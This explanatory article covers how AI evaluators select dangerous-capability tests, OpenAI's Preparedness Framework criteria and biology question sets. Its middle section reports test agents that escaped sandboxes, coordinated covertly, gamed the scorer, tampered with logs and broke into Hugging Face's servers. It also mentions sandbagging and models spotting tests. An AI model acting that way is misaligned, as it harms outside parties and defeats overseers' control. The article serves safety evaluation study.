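# How evaluators choose between improbable severe scenarios and measurable capabilities in dangerous-capability testing

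## What a dangerous-capability test measures and why tests must be chosen

A dangerous-capability test is a structured trial of whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something that could contribute to severe harm, or can help a person do it. Evaluators mostly test a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, to conduct large cyberattacks, and to carry out AI research or other long tasks without supervision. There are far more conceivable harms than anyone can test for, so evaluators have to decide how much effort to put into improbable catastrophes that are hard to stage, and how much into abilities that are easier to score and closer to a known danger.

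Evaluators run dangerous-capability tests on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. "General-purpose" means that one model can write software, answer questions about virology and operate a computer. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a set of draft guidelines, puts this breadth first among the difficulties of managing misuse risk, because people can use such a model in ways its developer never considered.

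Developers test their own models, usually through a team separate from the one that builds them. Governments also test models. The UK does so through its AI Security Institute, and American developers may again give the institute models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, wrote the draft guidelines under an earlier name. The center is in the Commerce Department, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes it as tiny, without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. The remaining evaluators are independent organisations such as METR. Their number may grow because six large companies have promised the White House that each will hire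 an external auditor by 31 December 2026, though the pledge is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

Companies use the test results to decide whether to release a model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry association's account of common practice, describes designated decision-makers who can stop a release or a training run. They follow a safety framework, a document that sets out how the company will manage severe risks. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A framework lists the harms the company undertakes to assess (its declared risks) and sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which the company requires safeguards or a halt. A typical threshold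 is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon. Companies can act without proof that a model has crossed a threshold, and in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices in this way.

### From a score to a harm

A dangerous-capability test produces a score, from which evaluators must infer how many deaths or how much financial damage could follow. For that harm to occur, the score must reflect a real ability, the ability must let a particular actor succeed at something, and that success must cause damage. A threat model describes this path: who the actor is, which steps the actor must complete, where the AI model helps, and what harm results.

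In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) quantify the risk from such a path. For cyberattacks, they multiply the number of groups that try a given type of attack, the attempts each group makes in a year, the probability that an attempt gets through every step, and the damage from a successful attempt. If, to use invented figures, a hundred criminal groups each make ten attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million, the annual loss is $20 million. If an AI model then doubles the success rate and lets each group make fifteen attempts a year, the annual loss rises to $60 million.

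The extra $40 million is the marginal risk, or the harm the model adds to what the same people could do anyway. The corresponding measure in a test is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the other tools available to them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes a higher chance of success ("efficacy uplift") from a larger number of attacks ("volume uplift") and from the ability to attack richer or better-defended victims ("target uplift"). This distinction matters when choosing a test because an evaluator who measured only the success rate in the invented case would have found half of the added loss.

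Marginal risk also depends heavily on who has the model. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 explainer from a Washington think tank, pictures each actor on a ladder with some rungs (money, materials, training, access) already in place, to which a model adds more. A model's explanation of uranium enrichment hardly brings a novice without centrifuges nearer to a bomb, but it might help a state programme that already owns them a good deal.

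Tests enter the chain at different points. Benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that a computer can usually score, come at the start. Developers use them for what the Frontier Model Forum calls relative capability assessments. If a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than an older one that the company judged safe to release, the company infers that the new one is also safe, without having to estimate how large the risk is.

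In a bottleneck assessment, experts first identify a step that stops most people who might attempt the harm, such as one that requires practical laboratory skill. Evaluators then test whether the model can help a novice complete that step. They often compare the novice's performance with a specialist's. If a novice using the model still does much worse than the specialist, the developer concludes that the obstacle remains.

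Threat simulations come closest to observing an actor's success. In the Forum's example, novices work through a safe imitation of the core steps of a biological attack, some with the model and some without, and the difference between the groups' results is the uplift. These results can differ widely from those at the earlier links. CSIS reports one study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A trial in which 153 participants worked in a laboratory, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on completing the work.

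Beyond that point there is very little to measure. Incident reports could in principle connect an actor's success to real damage, but Murray and colleagues find them too scarce for robust statistics. They instead ask specialists how likely a crime group would be to develop a certain kind of malware if a chosen benchmark task were the hardest the group's model could solve. The calculation depends on these answers, which are opinions, however carefully the researchers collect them.

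### Scenarios and capabilities

Evaluators can build a test from either end of this chain. A capability-based evaluation scores how well a model performs tasks that experts think are necessary to cause a harm. For example, an evaluator might ask the model about virology experiments that have gone wrong and compare its answers with those of medical professionals. A scenario-based evaluation starts from an imagined course of events and stages all or part of it. An evaluator might imagine that an AI agent running a firm's accounts learns that the firm is about to replace it. The evaluator would then build a mock office with mail and ledgers and watch what the agent does.

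Most real tests combine an imagined threat scenario with a measurement of capabilities. The virology questions are worth asking only because someone has already imagined an attacker who would need the answers. The UK institute's hardest simulated network stages an intrusion and measures the skills it takes. Two OpenAI models beat it, according to *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026). The Frontier Model Forum also concedes that the line between its bottleneck assessments and its threat simulations is not always precise.

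The two approaches still have different weaknesses. A good result on a capability test is relevant to every harm that requires the skill, but evaluators have to reason about the other steps leading to harm without testing them. A staged scenario tests more of those steps, but along only one path, so an agent that behaves well in the mock office may behave badly in another office with different mail.

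Unlike the virology questions, the mock office also raises the question of propensity, which is how often a model does a harmful thing that it is able to do. Ability and propensity don't always occur together. A model may help a criminal out of obedience, or it may break rules without having the skill to do much damage. Both were present in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a cyber test and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

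Both kinds of test rely on proxies, measurable tasks that stand in for a harmful ability no one can test directly. The usual proxy for hacking is the "capture the flag" exercise, a puzzle in which the solver breaks into a deliberately weak program. Many of these exercises were designed for entertainment and training. In the talk *Dangerous Capability Evals*, given when Gemini 1.5 was current, a Google DeepMind researcher described the company's use of them and called the link between tests and threat models "very rough". Proxies have become more realistic since then, but evaluators still have to argue for the link each time.

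### Why a score is a lower bound

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities, since completing a task shows that the model can do it, but not an upper bound. A model may fail a task it could do because the evaluator wrote poor instructions or withheld a useful tool. It may also refuse because of its safety training, which an attacker might get around, or underperform on purpose.

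Elicitation is the effort to draw out the most a model can do, and it can change test scores a lot. In the same DeepMind talk, the speaker reported that a few weeks of it had raised scores by about another 30%. Evaluators now commonly test versions of a model trained to refuse less, try many styles of prompt, add software tools and allow more computing time. Even so, the Frontier Model Forum advises leaving a margin, because outsiders keep finding better techniques after a release. Attackers can also combine two models that each fail alone, one good at ideas and the other at execution. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds it increasingly common for newer models to distinguish a test from real use, which could hide a dangerous ability until after release.

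A test score puts a floor on the tested ability, but not on risk. Scores often overstate what a model can do in practice, since real work is messier than a benchmark. Knowledge scores can also overstate risk for another reason. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may know hazardous facts and still refuse to share them. An evaluator can therefore underestimate the ability and overestimate the danger in the same test, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

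### How rare catastrophes dominate the sum

A common way to compare dangers is by expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. Suppose one scenario has a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 and would kill a million people. Its expected loss is 100 deaths a year. Another has a yearly probability of 1 in 100 and would kill a thousand people, so its expected loss is 10 deaths a year. The first is a hundred times less likely but a thousand times worse, so it accounts for 100 of the 110 expected deaths. An evaluator who divided a budget in proportion to expected loss would spend about nine-tenths of it on a scenario with about a 1 percent chance of happening in a century.

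That might be the right thing to do if we could rely on the 1 in 10,000 figure, which is the least reliable number in the example. Fifty years of records without the more common event would be fairly unsurprising if its annual probability were 1 in 100, but would nearly rule out 1 in 10, because the chance of going that long without one would then be about 0.5%. We would learn almost nothing about the rarer event from fifty years without it, because the chance of that is 99.5% if its annual probability is 1 in 10,000 and still 95% if it is 1 in 1,000. Yet the expected loss is 100 deaths a year at the first probability and 1,000 at the second. Evaluators of frontier models don't have even fifty years of records to work from.

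Without a record of past events, analysts estimate the probability from its parts. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) quotes a formula by Wisakanto and colleagues that multiplies the probability that a capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it does, and the probability that the misuse leads to harm. If these are 50%, 1% and 2%, the product is 1 in 10,000. Tests mainly help estimate the first factor. If each of the other two could be three times higher or lower, the product ranges from about 1 in 90,000 to about 1 in 1,100, and the expected loss from 11 to 900 deaths a year. The expected loss from the rare catastrophe could therefore be about the same as that from the ordinary one, or far larger than that from anything else on the list.

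Some industries work with probabilities this small. Murray and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. They would like AI developers to set limits on risk too, instead of on capability as current frameworks do. But they acknowledge that there is little data on actual harm from AI to check a risk model against. Biological weapons are a partial exception, because the lack of recent attacks puts an upper bound on their rate.

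Another problem with the sum is that anyone can add scenarios to it. A scenario with a billion deaths and an annual probability of 1 in 10 million also has an expected loss of 100 deaths a year, and no test could show that the probability is really 1 in a billion. Evaluators therefore need a screening rule to choose which scenarios they must assess. Murray and colleagues needed one for cyberattacks alone, because their lists of attackers, targets and methods gave 560 possible combinations. They dropped the implausible ones, such as amateur hackers attacking well-guarded defence sites, and favoured kinds of attack that had happened before. Because such a rule tends to discard scenarios that have never happened, they put a few novel ones back.

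### What limits the number of tests

Screening matters partly because many tests take a lot of time or money. Running a benchmark is often cheap, but building a good set of tests takes long enough that the AI Security Institute put thousands of hours into its first suites. Threat simulations with human participants are so expensive that the Frontier Model Forum doubts they are feasible for every model, and suggests running them periodically. Their results also go out of date quickly, because a developer may replace the model during a trial that takes months.

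Few people know how someone would actually make a biological weapon, and governments keep much of that knowledge secret. Even a well-funded developer may be unable to find anyone qualified to say whether a test resembles the real task.

Release schedules further limit which tests evaluators can run. The Forum estimated in 2025 that automated comparisons take days and that a bottleneck assessment takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if it finds something worrying. Competition pushes developers to keep testing periods short. Testing only just before release may also be too late for some dangers. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development.

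Some tests are dangerous to run. Evaluators cannot ethically have volunteers make a pathogen to check whether a model helps, so they substitute harmless organisms or written plans and accept a weaker inference. Cyber tests have proved less safe than they once looked. In some of its cyber tests, the UK's AI Security Institute gave AI agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs the agents used it against outsiders. In August 2026, Muncaster's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had attacked "real people and organizations". The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it was ready to resume most of its testing by 1 October, with tighter limits on internet access and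 staff monitoring the runs in real time.

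## OpenAI's five criteria and the July 2026 Hugging Face incident

In the first version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) said it would track four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which covered a model's ability to act, survive and improve itself without people. Testers would grade each risk from low to critical. OpenAI could release a model only if every grade, after safeguards, was medium or lower, and could keep developing it only if every grade was high or lower.

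OpenAI's stated aim was to "go deep" in these four areas and test for "any possible worst-case scenarios". Testing every possible scenario is impossible, and the method OpenAI described was more modest. It had looked for the smallest set of "tripwires" that any catastrophe it could reasonably envision would have to cross. It therefore used imagined scenarios to decide which capabilities to test, then measured those capabilities. This saves a great deal of work, because a single test of hacking skill is relevant to attacks on both power grids and banks. But a catastrophe that nobody imagined may not cross any of the tripwires. OpenAI wrote that its list was almost certainly incomplete, and it promised to keep searching for "unknown unknowns" through new research and by watching how people misused its models.

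### What the five criteria mean

The second version has a rule for getting onto the list. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published that April, a capability becomes a Tracked Category if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: it is possible to identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI leads to severe harm in that area.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
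- Severe: at least one plausible threat model in the area ends in severe harm, which for OpenAI means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or doing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Net new: without frontier AI, existing tools and resources (those of 2021, for example) could not produce the outcome at that scale, for that cost or in the hands of that actor.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

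In a footnote, OpenAI credits Meta's Frontier AI Framework, then recent, with part of the inspiration.

None of OpenAI's five criteria requires an estimate of probability. "Plausible" requires a path to the harm, but that path can be very unlikely. Severity is a threshold, so a scenario with a billion deaths counts no more than one with five thousand, and a risk can't qualify through a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous harm. The second criterion is the main one that keeps remote scenarios out. Anyone can invent a route to disaster, but OpenAI tracks it only if there is also a test whose score changes with the danger. This rule is practical for a company that has to test one model after another, but it also means that a risk can stay off the list because the available tests are poor.

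The fourth criterion uses a fixed baseline of 2021, so small yearly gains add up. If testers instead compared each new model with the previous year's tools, every model might add only a little, and no single step would look new. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI allows a moving baseline for its safeguards. It may relax them if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change, judges that overall risk doesn't meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the other developer.

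OpenAI places capabilities that do not meet every criterion but could still contribute to severe harm in its Research Categories. In 2025 there were five: nuclear and radiological weapons; autonomous replication and adaptation; sandbagging, or underperforming on tests; undermining safeguards; and long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a series of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack without human direction. OpenAI committed to developing threat models and tests for all five, but set no capability levels in these areas that would by themselves delay a release.

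### Four risks held against the criteria

Biological weapons fit the five criteria best. A novice who makes a known pathogen with a model's help could plausibly cause thousands of deaths. A person with the same training could not have made it with the tools of 2021. An epidemic is slower than an explosion, but nobody can reverse it. OpenAI also had tests, written by specialists, that covered the process from the first idea to the release of the agent. The measurability criterion requires tests to track the danger "closely", however. Models did not significantly help with laboratory work in the trial described earlier, so scores on written questions may track the danger only loosely.

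In 2023 the framework tracked nuclear weapons along with biological and chemical ones. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to the Research Categories in 2025, partly because building a bomb takes fissile material, specialised equipment and other things that a language model cannot supply. It also said that the necessary expertise is classified, so nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. OpenAI did not name the criterion that nuclear weapons fail, but the physical obstacles are relevant to whether a model makes anything newly possible, and the secrecy to whether OpenAI can measure it.

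These reasons deserve different weight. Scarce fissile material lowers the chance that a model leads to a bomb, while secrecy only prevents OpenAI from estimating that chance. OpenAI also judged nuclear risks likely to be of "substantially greater severity", apparently in comparison with radiological weapons. It gave nuclear risks priority in its research for that reason, but their severity wasn't enough for it to set a threshold. OpenAI did plan to consult American national security officials, and it continued to test whether its models refuse dangerous questions about weapons. Those tests don't measure how much a model's answers would help someone who got around the refusals.

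OpenAI's problem with persuasion was the type of harm, not the test. Its 2023 framework ranked persuasive ability from a low-quality article, through a typical op-ed, to content that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest, which OpenAI described as a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states. Sixteen months later it removed persuasion from the framework, saying that such risks do not meet its definition of severe harm and mostly need society-wide remedies. It now handles them through its usage policies, its rules for model behaviour and investigations of misuse. The decision is understandable, since a slow loss of trust in elections is hard to express as thousands of deaths and isn't instantaneous. But OpenAI's justification didn't include a finding that models were less persuasive than it had feared.

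Autonomous replication is the case closest both to science fiction and to the July 2026 incident. OpenAI defines it as a model surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources, with illegal acts that add up to severe harm. In 2023, the ability to "survive and replicate in the wild" was enough for a critical grade. In 2025, OpenAI split model autonomy into parts. It kept AI self-improvement as a Tracked Category because it considered the danger distinct and possibly irremediable, and had separate tests for it. It moved replication and long-range autonomy to the Research Categories because their threat models were not yet mature enough. The definition of replication also excludes any case that uses a capability tracked elsewhere, so a model that hacked its way to new computers would count under cybersecurity.

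The order of these steps is a little odd, because two of the five criteria require a causal path to severe harm before OpenAI tracks a category, yet the framework describes OpenAI developing threat models for categories it already tracks. All three 2025 categories also come from the 2023 list, which OpenAI drew up before it had the criteria. OpenAI may have used the criteria partly as reasons to remove items from that list. Nothing in the framework shows that OpenAI started without a list and applied the criteria to every conceivable danger.

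### Automated scores and the studies that check them

OpenAI sets two thresholds for each category on the list. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" if it opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. A High model needs safeguards before release and suitable security during development. A Critical model also needs safeguards against severe harm during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

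Every model the framework covers first goes through "scalable evaluations", which are automated tests of proxies. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score at which the model may have reached High or Critical. OpenAI sets this score in advance, which makes it harder to explain away an awkward result. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive". This might be a laboratory study, an attack on the model by human experts or an assessment by an outside organisation. The group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

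OpenAI explained this division of labour by the pace of releases. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it wrote that it could now improve models often, sometimes without a major training run, so the tests had to keep up. But if a model stays below the indicative scores, the committee may recommend no further action, and the slower study that could have revealed a mistake may never take place for that model. OpenAI's answer is to run periodic deep dives to check that the automated tests still measure the right things. How well this works depends on how fast models change between checks.

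### What happened in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking skill of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a research model of similar scale that it did not intend to release. In one of the tests, ExploitGym, a model must find and exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string, or "flag", as proof. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it ran the test without the classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity in its products, to estimate the most the models could do. The 2025 framework calls for this kind of elicitation, including using a model version that almost never refuses.

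Each agent was supposed to work in its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got past the controls meant to isolate them, left one another messages on a shared internal service and reached the internet. They then looked for answers to the test, and some searched Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems, ran code on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data. No human had directed them to do so. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data or products.

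Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' behaviour and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a summary post of the same title, Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents, all in separate sandboxes, that used the unsanctioned message board from 7 to 13 July. Within four hours, agents had developed a cheat that worked across all of ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting it, and tried to tamper with logs.

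According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. The first messages between agents date from May, during training, so readers depend mainly on OpenAI's own account of how the behaviour began.

That account puts much of the blame on the difficulty of the test. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some tasks may have no known solution. These 198 tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Evaluators have a good reason to include very hard tasks, since they learn little about the limits of a model's ability from a test it can complete. Here the same tasks gave persistent agents a reason to look for another way to succeed. Most agents had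 already obtained the right flag by cheating, but they continued because they had read that the scorer also checked how a solver had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

This complicates the rule that a test score is a lower bound on ability. An agent that copies an answer gains the point without showing the skill being tested, so its score could be too high. But intruding on another company to get the answer may take more skill than the task itself, and the score would not measure that skill.

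OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that it did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the shared service, security staff found that agents had taken control of it. The staff shut the service down, made repairs and let the cyber tests resume on 7 July. OpenAI began investigating on 19 July after an alert of its own, and connected that alert to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day.

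These tests also lacked a safeguard that OpenAI already had, software that reads a model's written reasoning (its "chain of thought") for signs of misconduct. OpenAI explains in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated this monitoring on large training runs and on models its own staff were using, which it considered the riskiest work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

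OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is for the system as it stood in late August, after OpenAI had studied the incident. It is still plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One noted that an attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" before carrying on, and others declined to take part.

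### Did the criteria miss the risk, or did OpenAI misjudge the model?

One can read the incident as a failure of the criteria. It involved carrying out a long cyberattack without human direction and getting around safeguards, which correspond closely to two of the Research Categories, long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards. The 2023 framework tracked model autonomy as a risk. On this reading, OpenAI stopped tracking most of that risk in 2025 because the criteria required risks to be measurable, and it had an incident of roughly that kind the following year.

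OpenAI's next step gives this reading some support. By 1 September it had built a test from ExploitGym's hardest tasks, with tempting but forbidden targets placed around them, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went for the forbidden targets in 56% of tests, while Astra, OpenAI's next model, never did. If OpenAI could measure this tendency within about six weeks of discovering the incident, it could probably have measured something like it beforehand. But knowing exactly what to look for must have helped, and a test modelled on one incident may be little help in predicting the next.

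The other reading is that the framework already covered the danger and OpenAI misjudged the model. The 2025 cybersecurity entry includes the risk that models could bypass safeguards "such as sandboxing or monitoring services" and so compromise OpenAI's ability to "track and mitigate all other risks", which fairly describes what an escape from a test would mean. OpenAI had also rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High for cybersecurity, and the framework requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour in any large-scale internal deployment of a High model. The entry for long-range autonomy requires a report on such safeguards. Pachocki's explanation and the missed warnings of May and June fit this reading, and no list of categories would have made the staff on call stop the run.

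Some outsiders thought the misjudgement went further and that the models might already have passed the Critical threshold, as Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* (2026) reported four days after OpenAI disclosed its part. A model can meet that threshold by devising and carrying out a novel end-to-end attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. The evidence for this view is that the agents used previously unknown flaws and nobody guided them. The evidence against it is that many agents pooled their work over several days and found passwords that other people had left exposed. It's also debatable how well defended a target has to be to count as hardened. OpenAI later called Astra the first model it had placed at Critical, which implies that it never placed the research model there.

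The second reading fits more of the facts, but it leaves out where OpenAI had put its protections. The framework applies mainly to deployments. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and safeguards against its own misbehaviour when OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. Testing an unreleased research model does not clearly count as either kind of use. OpenAI could choose to apply the framework during development if it forecast a severe risk, but that again depends on judging the model correctly in advance. The underlying assumption was that releasing a model creates danger and testing only reveals it, but in July the test itself created the danger, and good elicitation made it worse. OpenAI later found that its ordinary ChatGPT instructions and software could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

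The agents copied some private data, which was also far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The rule was written to prevent thousands of deaths, so by its own standard it did not fail. But a small event can be the early form of a much larger one, and OpenAI called this incident a "warning shot". A framework that screens by the size of the final harm gives evaluators little reason to look for such small events.

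### Astra and the rewriting of the framework

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reports that the company could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability, the highest in its framework, in its next model, Astra. OpenAI reached this conclusion from tests and expert assessments before it had finished investigating the Hugging Face incident, in which Astra had played no part. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to all of the model's work as an agent.

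On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, drawing on evidence from both tiers of testing. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, an automated test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it produced working attacks on both. The threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", so OpenAI still had to infer from a few systems to many, but this is a much smaller inference than going from a puzzle score to a bioweapon. Independent tests on simulated company networks later supported the rating.

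If a model is rated Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. In 2025 the company had not yet specified them, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Astra seems to have reached it before the update. OpenAI slowed development by pausing reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and by holding back its largest planned run until 28 August. It declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release in the same announcement that confirmed the rating. OpenAI described those safeguards in some detail, but outsiders had no standard written beforehand to compare them with.

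Those safeguards address two routes to harm: an attacker using the model, and the model taking unauthorised action on its own. Safeguards against the second now apply during development as well as after release, which closes part of the gap that the July incident exposed. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The company now requires this monitoring for all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

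OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. In May, when it published a separate document for legal requirements, OpenAI (2026) had still called the framework the foundation of its approach. It now wanted the framework to cover training as well as deployment and to combine monitoring, alignment and security. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked the decision to both the breach and the Astra rating. Who would do the work was disputed. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, and OpenAI replied that the team remained.

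The direction of the revision became clearer on 28 September, when OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence about the risk, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as in those industries, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

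A safety case would change what happens when evidence is missing. Under the 2025 framework, a risk without a good test stays in the Research Categories, and OpenAI can still release the model. A developer writing a safety case would have to give some reason to think the risk is low, and the lack of a test is a poor reason. This could bring back a difficulty that the five criteria were good at avoiding, because someone must decide which dangers the safety case has to cover, and a critic can always propose another. OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents, which suggests that it will begin with dangers it has already seen.

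OpenAI again paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, described training frontier models without live internet access and reviewing each model before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. By then, OpenAI was also using safety cases. It does not appear to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by early December, so the five criteria of April 2025 seem to remain its published rule for deciding which capabilities to track.

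## Biological weapons: from question sets to laboratory trials

Biological weapons fit OpenAI's five criteria better than the other dangers it considered, but evaluators cannot measure the danger directly because they cannot stage an engineered pandemic. Every test is therefore a proxy for some part of one. The tests range from question sets for the model to laboratory trials with beginners.

Developers put a lot of effort into these proxies for an event they consider unlikely. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) placed the subject among "low-probability/high-impact scenarios" and acknowledged that the company's own staff disagree about the size of the risk. It gave two main reasons for prioritizing biology anyway, neither of which is an estimate of probability. A virus can spread far beyond its first target, and cheaper materials and equipment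 have weakened obstacles that used to stop attackers. Prioritizing biology also meant doing less elsewhere. According to the system card released with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran no chemical or nuclear tests of its own and relied on government partners for both.

### Questions for the model

Most biology testing consists of questions that a computer can grade. Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight developers in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* and found that such question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. One common set has 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, which Ho and Berg compare to a science quiz. Another, LAB-Bench, covers research skills such as reading figures and finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Its creators added those mistakes to published protocols,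 so an attacker could look up the correct versions.

These question sets test what a model knows, but not whether a person could act on it. They were still useful when models scored poorly, because a model that fails textbook questions is unlikely to guide anyone through an attack. Models now outscore human experts on most of the sets, and Ho and Berg consider a high score highly ambiguous.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wrote the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to be harder and more practical. Its questions are about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong, and they draw on experience that people rarely write down. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of the experts in early 2025, according to METR (2026). Claude Mythos Preview scored 57% in 2026, according to *Section 2*, an outside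 summary of that model's system card.

The VCT leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes it as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. The VCT also tests the model alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a study in which novices answered such questions, either with models or with only the internet. On the VCT, novices with models averaged 28%, slightly better than the virologists had, while those with only the internet averaged 5%. Across all the question sets, models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17% and multiplied their odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This is strong evidence that beginners can get useful answers from a model, at least when someone else has written the question.

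METR estimates that the VCT cost about $0.4 million to create and LAB-Bench $2.9 million. A finished set is cheap to reuse, but much of its value comes from showing that models are worse than experts, and most sets lose that value within months.

### Plans written by people

In a planning trial, people write out how they would carry out an attack, and specialists grade the plans. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes two early trials in which access to a model had little effect. RAND, an American research institute, published one in 2024 and found no statistically significant difference between plans written with and without a model. Its participants used models that still refused dangerous requests, which may have hidden some of the effect. OpenAI's trial of the same year had 100 participants, half biologists with doctorates and half students. Access to GPT-4 improved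 their accuracy slightly at most, and the difference was not significant. Both trials tested models that are now several generations old.

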